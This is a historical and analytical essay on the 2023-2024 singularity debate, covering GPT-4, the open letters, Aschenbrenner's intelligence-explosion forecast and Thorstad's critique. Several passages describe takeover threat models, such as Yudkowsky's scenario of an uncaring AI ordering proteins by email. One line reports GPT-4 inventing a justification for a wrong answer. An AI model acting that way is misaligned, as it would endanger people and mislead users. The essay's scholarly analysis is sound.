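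ChatGPT's release widened the audience for the singularity debate, though it added no evidence about Good's loop because the program could not design its successor. People who had watched it write a sonnet or correct a spreadsheet formula could wonder what came next without seeing a scaling curve. Editors now had a reason to print what AI researchers had been telling one another for years. Within seven months, newspapers were reporting warnings of human extinction from the heads of AI companies, and The New York Times had run a long article about whether the Singularity had arrived.

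### GPT-4 and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. About a week later, researchers at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper. They argued that an early version of GPT-4 was a step toward AGI, a claim that no other major technology company had made in a research paper.

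The researchers could not rely on published tests, because they might have been in GPT-4's training data. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that the model could even reproduce a code that Google had hidden in one set of test questions to show whether a model had trained on them. His team therefore made up tasks that nobody was likely to have posted online. Bubeck's daughter liked unicorns, so one night he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a programming language for technical diagrams. The drawing was crude but had a head, a horn, legs and a tail. According to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times, the researchers then deleted the lines of code that drew the horn and asked for a unicorn again, and GPT-4 put the horn back. They also asked it how to stack a book, nine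 eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on top of them.

These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 did more than repeat passages from its training data, but they are a much weaker measure of general intelligence. The researchers chose the tasks and judged the answers themselves, and acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the work, because Microsoft had tested a version without the later safety training and said that the public version was less powerful. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of companies turning the research format into publicity. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), the computer scientist Talia Ringer said the paper combined interesting phenomena with "some really over-the-top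 claims". Bubeck and his manager chose the title partly for promotion, thinking it would capture other researchers' imagination. It also appealed to journalists. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* led with the paper's phrase "strikingly close to human-level performance".

Bubeck acknowledged GPT-4's limits. When he gave it a short sum and asked which single digit to change to get a different total, it picked a digit without trying the alternatives, failed, and then generated a justification for its wrong answer. It also could not prove theorems that people did not know how to prove. Bubeck thought proving such theorems would be the clean test of intelligence, and wondered what it would mean if a future model proved the Riemann hypothesis in a form that no human could understand. He thought it plausible that a machine would produce new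 mathematics but was not sure it would happen. He was less cautious about programming, and called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding".

Like many researchers that spring, he also described feeling that progress was accelerating. As a student he had expected programs to master Go by the end of the 2010s and language perhaps twenty years later, but both had happened within one decade. He worried about where the acceleration would lead, though he did not know whether it would continue.

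### Two open letters, an article and a resignation

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could enforce. The risks cited in the letter included propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

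More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed the letter at first, including Elon Musk, and the total later passed 31,000. The letter cited the Microsoft paper, then a week old, and OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company in July. The letter's lasting contribution was to put loss of control over AI on the political agenda.

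Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article that TIME published the same day, he wrote that the danger would come after AI became smarter than people, and that a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. He argued that nobody knew how to make such a system care about human beings, and that an AI that did not care would use their atoms for something else. He compared people fighting it to the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first. Researchers could not learn from failure as engineers normally do, he argued, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. Reaching GPT-4 had taken more than 60 years of research, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long.

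Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, a falling limit on computing power, and a register of every advanced chip sold. He wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if that meant some risk of nuclear war. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later he replied that he had meant conventional attacks, and that countries should not let a nuclear power's threat of retaliation deter them. Commenters on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a forum copy of the article, noted that the subject had come up at a White House press briefing.

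The article presented the most extreme version of the argument in a general magazine, but with little of its support. Yudkowsky asserted that extinction was the most likely result and gave analogies for it. He covered the step from a clever program to control of the physical world in two sentences, in which the AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. A reader who thought that step would take years, with many visible failures on the way, would have no reason to accept his point about the first try.

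Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss because he had developed much of the technology. He left Google at the age of 75, and the news broke on 1 May. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he now told MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views", a remark that Fortune (2023) repeated for business readers. He reasoned that many copies of the same digital model can learn different things at once and share them exactly, whereas people have to teach one another slowly through language. Some reports presented his resignation as a protest against Google, but Hinton corrected this and said the company had acted responsibly. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, noted that he also gave his age as a reason for leaving. By the end of the year he was telling interviewers that it was too late to stop the technology, and WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey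 Hinton* took its title from that view.

The last and shortest of the spring's warnings, on 30 May, was a single sentence of 22 words that named reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed supporters including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such fears only in private.

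The statement was short enough that people who agreed about little else could sign it. It did not explain how extinction would happen or what the signatories proposed to do, so the heads of the AI companies could sign without committing themselves to anything. Even so, the signatures published on 30 May showed that the fear of superhuman AI was not confined to online forums.

### The newspapers use the word

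The pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and the extinction statement do not contain the word "singularity", but Musk used it on 16 May in an interview at a Tesla factory, which CNBC (2023) broadcast that evening. When David Faber asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, Musk replied that people call the arrival of AGI a singularity because it is "so hard to predict what will happen after that". InvestorPlace's *What Does Elon Musk Really Think About AI* reports that he also saw a strong probability of an "age of abundance" and some chance, which he hoped was small, that AI would destroy humanity. Musk was describing Vinge's event horizon, which Vinge placed at greater-than-human intelligence, but he placed it earlier, at AGI, which need only match human intelligence.

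On 11 June, The New York Times published *Silicon Valley confronts the idea that the singularity is here* (Streitfeld, 2023), which defined the Singularity as the moment when a new technology unites people with machines and divides history into before and after. It might come through people adding a computer's power to their own minds, or through computers becoming complex enough to think. A self-aware machine could then improve itself faster than any team of scientists, compressing centuries of progress into years or months. This definition combines the three meanings that Yudkowsky separated in 2007 and adds self-awareness, which Good's argument does not require.

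Streitfeld gave the enthusiasts and the sceptics about equal space. Kurzweil stood by his old dates. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who had doubted self-driving cars and cryptocurrency, had changed his mind about language models. "If this isn't 'the Singularity,' it's certainly a singularity", he said, meaning a technology that would speed up much of art and science. This is a far weaker claim than Vinge's, since the printing press did the same. Among the sceptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared believers to people who want eternal life without God, and the novelist Charles Stross expected companies to use the technology mainly to replace slow and expensive staff. Streitfeld noted that AI had arrived just as Silicon Valley was recovering from layoffs and the collapse of cryptocurrency, and suggested that the Singularity might first appear as a way to cut jobs.

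Streitfeld also discussed "emergent abilities", which small models reportedly lack and larger ones suddenly have. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a model earns a point only if all five digits of a sum are correct, and it gets each digit right independently with probability p. Its score is p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score jumps from 3% to 59%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. Streitfeld presented this as researchers seeing what they wanted to see, but the larger model really can do the sums. If anything, the result makes progress easier to forecast, since it removes some of the surprises.

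Axios' *The singularity is here, again*, also from 2023, was shorter and more dismissive. It defined the Singularity as an irreversible point at which AI becomes self-improving and more powerful than humankind, which is close to Good. The writer rated the threat level "Minimal" and gave three main reasons:

- Experts who could not tell what AI would do next month could not date the Singularity.
- Billions of angry people, or a rival army, would attack a godlike machine.
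- Such a machine might need quantum computers or fusion power, which were years away.

Uncertainty about the date is no reason to think the date is distant. The prospect of an attack also doesn't help much against software that runs in many places and that businesses depend on. The third reason has proved wrong, since the models of 2026 run on ordinary chips and electricity. The writer's best point was that outsiders could not inspect the newest models and should therefore be suspicious of extreme claims about them. Three years later the tone had changed, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) opened with AI leaders declaring that their technology had reached the threshold.

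### Hofstadter changes his mind

At the end of June, a podcast interview circulated in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that his beliefs about the mind were collapsing. Hofstadter had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from loops of symbols. He had been one of the best-known critics of language models. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 gave a date when asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time.

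*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) includes a transcript in which Hofstadter explains why he changed his mind. He learned to program around 1960, when one typing error would ruin a program, and concluded that making such rigid machines behave fluidly would take hundreds of years. Then computers beat the world champions at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began to write poetry. He now thought machines might surpass people soon. Asked what "soon" meant, he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He said people would then be a small phenomenon compared with something "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". He found this terrifying and thought about it every day.

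He was describing Vinge's Singularity without using the word. His testimony is valuable because his own theory had predicted the opposite and he had nothing to sell. It is evidence that fluent language and apparent reasoning were easier to produce than a leading theorist of the mind had believed. It is little help in predicting dates, as he admitted. He was also surprised partly because his picture of the technology was incomplete. He could not see how thought could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. Signals do travel one way during the calculation of each token, but the model then uses its own output as input for the next token, which creates a loop through the text, as commenters on the transcript pointed out.

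Hofstadter had voiced similar fears in private since at least 2014, so the change was less sudden than the headlines suggested. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* reported that he was alarmed but still objected to GPT-4.

### Those who wanted to hurry and those who wanted to stop

Some people who expected superhuman AI did not want protection from it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to a May 2022 Twitter post by a user called Beff Jezos. Forbes later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name plays on effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of the funding for AI safety. Supporters started adding "e/acc" to their profiles in 2023, and the wider press noticed the movement that November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back.

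The founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours life, because matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and turn it into entropy, and living things do this well. Intelligence does it better, it says, and a market economy better still, because competition keeps finding new uses for resources. It holds that regulation suppresses the variety that competition needs, and therefore recommends letting the process run and speeding it towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity". The movement professed no special loyalty to biological life and expected intelligence to move into machines in order to spread to the stars.

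Even if the physics is right, it does not show that people should help the process along. One reader compared the argument to a doctor refusing to treat a patient's cancer because the universe tends to reclaim the nutrients in her body. Most supporters probably cared more about the practical conclusion that governments should leave AI companies alone. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm had invested in dozens of AI companies according to Mother Jones, argued for the same conclusion without the thermodynamics. In an October 2023 manifesto, he described deaths that faster AI development could have prevented as a form of murder.

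The accelerationists and Yudkowsky both expected AI to surpass people, and both expected the more intelligent party to prevail. Yudkowsky had originally founded the Singularity Institute to bring the Singularity about sooner. They disagreed about whether the successors would be worth having. The e/acc notes dismiss the possibility of highly intelligent machines with no inner life, arguing that evolution would put them at a disadvantage, but offer no evidence for this. Yudkowsky thought that a mind could be extremely capable and value nothing that people value. If he was right, speeding up AI development would destroy everything the accelerationists hoped to spread.

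Some critics rejected the premises of both camps. Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, described both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as thin philosophical cover for the technology industry's usual impulses. In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Morozov (2023) gave the name "A.G.I.-ism" to the belief that AGI is inevitable and, once safe, good for everyone. He thought it led people to adapt to public problems that they could solve. His example was a scheme in Chicago that rewarded passengers for avoiding crowded trains, when the city could have paid for better ones. He suggested that libraries and scholarships would also produce more intelligence. The criticism fits Altman well but Yudkowsky poorly, because Yudkowsky demands a worldwide ban and so does not regard AGI as inevitable. Morozov was right that a technology can distort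 public spending before it exists, but this has no bearing on whether it will exist.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common objection in 2023 was that warnings about future superintelligence draw attention away from damage that AI is already doing. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a paper published in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, had already worried that vivid stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing current issues. The pause letter made the dispute public. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors, whose "stochastic parrots" paper is the first reference in the letter, replied within days that the real harms came from companies that exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power. In June, an editorial in Nature said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not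 constructive", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

The objection includes the factual claim that people who hear about extinction care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people through the survey company Prolific, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ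 in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first study they raised it by 0.18. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

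In one contrary result, from the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study, with 4,800 people, partly to check such findings. There, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their figures imply a plausible range for the effect of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

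This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it covers only part of what the critics feared. Participants read five headlines once, rather than following months of coverage, and the researchers measured their opinions straight afterwards. Prolific's volunteers were balanced by sex and politics but were not a random sample of either country. Above all, participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. The experiments cannot show whether the extinction statement took time away from laws on bias or surveillance. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and treated the distraction claim as false.

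The low ratings for existential risk mattered to campaigners as much as the absence of a distraction effect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health.

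## 2024: books and company essays attach dates to superintelligence

Few of the warnings of 2023 included dates. In 2024, people who built AI or invested in it published dates for human-level AI and superintelligence, and one of them included the calculations behind his forecast. The dates ranged from 2026 to 2045. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought AI might outdo Nobel Prize winners as early as 2026, while Ray Kurzweil still expected the Singularity in 2045.

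Vernor Vinge died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, before most of the year's books and essays on superintelligence were published. Obituaries linked his 1993 paper to current arguments about superintelligent AI, and Ars Technica called him the "father of the tech singularity" in its headline. He had predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. His wider range, 2005 to 2030, still had six years left, and most of the new forecasts for superhuman machines fell within it.

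### Kurzweil keeps his dates

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in June 2024, Kurzweil kept the dates from his 2005 book, predicting that a machine would pass a strict version of the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity would come around 2045. He still defined the Singularity as the merger of people with AI. He expected people to connect the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, which by 2045 would multiply their mental capacity millions of times.

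Kurzweil's two dates are sixteen years apart because his Singularity begins when people merge with machines, not when a machine first outthinks them. Language models had made 2029 look reasonable, but they had done little to support 2045, which depends on tiny devices that can link billions of brain cells to a computer.

Kurzweil had become more cautious since 2005 about describing what would follow the Singularity. He wrote, "We cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity," which is close to Vinge's position. He also stressed that the word "singularity" was a metaphor.

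Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book came out, and concluded that the world was on schedule. That is a doubling every sixteen months. In 2001 he had reported a doubling every year, which would have produced an increase of about 260,000 times over eighteen years. The two sets of figures may not cover the same machines, but on these figures the growth rate had fallen, though he had expected it to rise.

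Readers disagreed about how far to trust Kurzweil. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text on a University of Southern California site (not Amodei's essay of the same title), he judged 86% of his own predictions correct in 2010, but some independent estimates were much lower. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as true, and a smaller share of those for 2019. Such percentages mix easy predictions with hard ones. The 2029 date for human-level AI was his boldest prediction and has held up better than most of the others. He first gave it in 1999, and in 2022 machine-learning researchers still expected human-level AI around 2060.

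### Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most detailed case for an early date. He had worked at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. He said the company had treated his request for outside experts' comments on a safety document as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay, and launched a fund to invest in AGI. He stood to gain if investors believed him, but he had published enough of his reasoning for readers to check it.

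In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the largest models had roughly tripled each year, an increase of about half an order of magnitude. Algorithms had improved at a similar rate, so developers needed about a third as much computing each year to get the same result. Together, the two trends multiplied effective computing power by about ten each year.

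| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

Four years at this rate give a factor of 10,000, but Aschenbrenner's headline figure was 100,000. The nearly five years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 give about 60,000. Reaching 100,000 also requires a training cluster costing about $100 billion. The yearly rate has held up well and is close to the actual growth Scott Alexander reported in his review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast.

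The step from computing power to ability is weaker. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that an equal increase in effective computing power should bring an equal jump in ability, leading to models that could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The scaling laws alone do not support this. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, 100,000 times as much computing cuts a model's loss by 44%, but nobody could tell from that number whether the model could do research. The argument therefore relies on the comparison with schoolchildren, which Aschenbrenner admitted was highly imperfect. GPT-4 beat most high-school students in exams but, unlike them, could not work on a project for a week.

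Aschenbrenner expected a third kind of progress to solve this problem. He called it "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. The evaluation organisation METR had tested GPT-4 on tasks that require a series of actions. The base model succeeded on 5% of them, the version OpenAI released on 20%, and versions with better training and tools on nearly 40%.

He thought the largest gain would come from letting models think for longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, or a few minutes of thought if people think at about 100 tokens a minute. Several million tokens would be months of thought. In experiments with the board game Hex, a program with a tenth of the training could play equally well by using about sixteen times as much computing during play. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking would equal roughly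 1,000 times more training, about the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner also wrote that the forecast could fail if the laboratories ran short of training text. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a standard copy of the public web contained about 30 trillion without duplicates. Training on the same text again stops helping after about sixteen passes. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", but expected the laboratories to find a way for models to learn from practice, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had become superhuman at Go by playing against itself.

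He argued that AGI would come either soon or much later, because companies could raise their spending on one model from a million dollars to a hundred billion only once. The next such increase would exceed the world's output. Chip designers could likewise specialise their chips for AI only once. Progress would therefore slow after the early 2030s, and if AGI had not arrived by then, it might take decades. This is a good reason not to treat every year of the century as equally likely, but it does not show that AGI will arrive in 2027 in particular.

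According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its models, by January 2026. Programming is only part of research, but chatbots had become working agents as quickly as Aschenbrenner expected.

### From automated researchers to superintelligence

In the second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, which opens with Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, Aschenbrenner estimated how many automated researchers a company could run in 2027:

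- A dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, and also about an hour's use of one A100, a common AI chip.
- At that price, 30 million such chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
- A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens equal the thinking of about 170 million people. Aschenbrenner rounded this to 200 million.
- Keeping half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million researchers, where a leading laboratory had a few hundred.

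The calculation assumes that AGI will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo and need no more tokens than a person. Even if it needed a hundred times as many, there would still be a million researchers, so the argument holds despite large errors in these assumptions.

Aschenbrenner then treated the change as a millionfold increase in research effort but assumed it would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold, because the researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for experiments. Ten years of progress at half an order of magnitude a year would then take one year. That would be another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from machines that already matched expert researchers.

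The whole conclusion depends on this factor of ten, which is a guess. In support of it, Aschenbrenner pointed out that most new ideas can be tested on small models, which takes little computing power. Colleagues at AI laboratories had also told him that researchers who avoided bugs and chose their experiments well could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. His friend James Bradbury made the best objection. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, and Bradbury thought this was because they lack computing power. If so, a hundred million more researchers would not help much either without more chips. Aschenbrenner replied that academics often work on the wrong problems and do not know what the laboratories have learned. His reply is plausible but does not show that the factor is ten rather than two.

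A second question is whether the acceleration would sustain itself. In the standard economic model of research, the growth rate of software efficiency S depends on research effort R:

growth rate of S = k·R^λ·S^(−β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, the number of researchers rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), which gives the earlier equation with a = λ − β. S reaches infinity in finite time if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

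Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms had become 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. Since efficiency grew at a constant rate, R^λ must have risen as fast as S^β, so r is log 100 divided by log 10, or 2. But at his own trend rates, computing power also grew a hundredfold in those years. If the extra chips contributed to the progress, the true r is lower, and automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would fall short of his forecast.

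Researchers at Google DeepMind used the same ratio in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They judged the evidence "not conclusive" but thought an explosion plausible enough to prepare for. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop needs a strong connection between efficiency gains and the particular abilities that find further gains. The loop could be strong inside AI research and still do little for the rest of the economy.

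Aschenbrenner called an overnight intelligence explosion implausible. In his slower scenario, AI makes research up to twice as fast in 2026 or 2027, three times as fast a year later, and ten times as fast by 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence by the end of the decade. Other defenders of the intelligence explosion now expect a similar pace. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the process would take months and reports that few people still expect it to happen overnight.

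Much of the essay's influence came from its political predictions. Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would treat superintelligence as its most important defence project, and that the laboratories would leak their key discoveries to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported these claims to political readers, along with his remark that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming.

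### Altman's few thousand days and Amodei's compressed century

Altman (2024) gave much less support for his date. He wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay published on 23 September, that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)" but could take longer. Two thousand days from publication would end in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. Wheeler (2024), a former head of the US communications regulator, pointed out that only about two thousand days had passed since OpenAI introduced GPT-1. Morris (2024) led with the date in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*.

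Altman's reason, which Parekh quotes in *AI*, was that "deep learning worked". It had improved predictably with scale, and companies had spent more and more on it. His argument is Branwen's scaling hypothesis with a date added, but it doesn't include calculations like Aschenbrenner's.

Altman promised a repaired climate, colonies in space and the discovery of all of physics. He acknowledged that AI would disrupt the labour market, and thought everyone could share in the prosperity if computing became cheap enough. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Gary Marcus published a corrected copy of the essay and called the original a sales pitch. Nine days after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion from investors.

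*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay published in October, was more specific about the benefits that would follow "powerful AI", a term Amodei preferred to AGI. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 or much later, and gave almost no argument for the date.

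Amodei expected such AI, once it existed, to compress a century of scientific progress into five to ten years. In biology, this would prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. The essay also covered mental health, poverty, democracy and the meaning of work. Amodei, who headed a company known for its warnings, explained that fear was not enough to motivate people and that "we need hope as well". EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* used this passage to defend him against the charge of salesmanship.

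Altman did not use the word "singularity" in his essay. Amodei used it for a view he rejected, that AI would transform the world within seconds or days. He thought intelligence would soon run into other limits: cells take time to grow, clinical trials take time to run, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people make laws and refuse to change their habits. His forecast was still extreme by ordinary standards, but it was not a singularity in Vinge's sense, because he thought he could describe the result disease by disease. In the sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, which made his earliest date about a year later than the one he had given fifteen months before.

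### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner's essay came out, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) published *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad granted that machines might reach human intelligence, which earlier critics had often denied, but he disputed the claim that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude. As a warning, he cited a famous 1960 model in which the world's population, growing hyperbolically, became infinite in 2026.

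Thorstad gave five reasons for doubt:

- Growth of this kind would be extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one.
- One bottleneck is enough to slow a process. If engineers make nine tenths of a program instantaneous and cannot improve the rest, the program runs only ten times faster.
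- Physical limits intervene. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing had brought only steady, linear gains.

He then argued that the best-known defences do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), had assumed that each increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, who differed only a little from an average person but had designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will hold up over many generations. Turing's talent for design was also far more unusual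 than his general intelligence.

Bostrom had modeled the rate of AI improvement as the effort applied to improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. His argument for an intelligence explosion assumed that the difficulty falls as the machine becomes more intelligent, and he cited Moore's law as a case of steady doubling with constant effort. Thorstad showed that the research effort was not constant, since chipmakers had to increase it eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep the doublings going.

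This correction refutes Bostrom's reading of history, but it helps Thorstad less than it seems to. Doubling every two years made chips about three million times denser over the same period. An eighteenfold increase in effort for a three-millionfold gain gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If chips had been able to do their own research in proportion to their power, they would easily have supplied the extra effort. Thorstad's argument therefore depends mostly on his fifth reason, which depends partly on the choice of units. Players' strength in chess and Go is measured on a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a straight line on that scale means the odds grow exponentially.

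Thorstad invited defenders to supply a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR published one in 2025. It measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Amodei's sequel cites about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5; models from 2024 managed well under one hour. But developers had also increased their computing power exponentially, so the measure does not show that intelligence grows faster than its inputs.

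Tom Davidson and a philosopher replied directly in the 2025 paper *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, which requires the extreme growth that Thorstad attacked, from a weak one, which requires less growth but would worry safety researchers almost as much. The reason for worry does not depend on infinite growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that safeguards adequate for one level of AI could soon fail if software progress accelerated. A related talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, conceded that the most extreme scenarios were highly improbable.

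In the online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that doubling the copies of an AI is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. The philosopher replied with the example of copying Ava, a talented engineer. The copies wouldn't bring one another new ideas, but they could retrain, and a company that hired other people would soon run out of candidates as good as Ava. The reader answered that a firm made up only of Avas would have all her blind spots. Both points are sound, and they suggest that adding copies would help a great deal at first and then steadily less.

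Thorstad wrote that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His paper shows that the philosophers who defended an explosion had assumed the growth they needed to prove, but it does not establish that much. Aschenbrenner's claim is harder to reject on these grounds because it requires software to improve by about five orders of magnitude, after which progress may slow again, and Thorstad himself said that diminishing returns might not matter much over short distances. People still dispute how many chips the automated researchers would need and how long each round of improvement would take. As *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out, a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next.

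### Slowing progress and the reasoning models

In November 2024, AI companies seemed to have run into the data problem Aschenbrenner had described. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall", but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest believers in scaling, told a conference in December that training on ever more text would end because there is only one internet.

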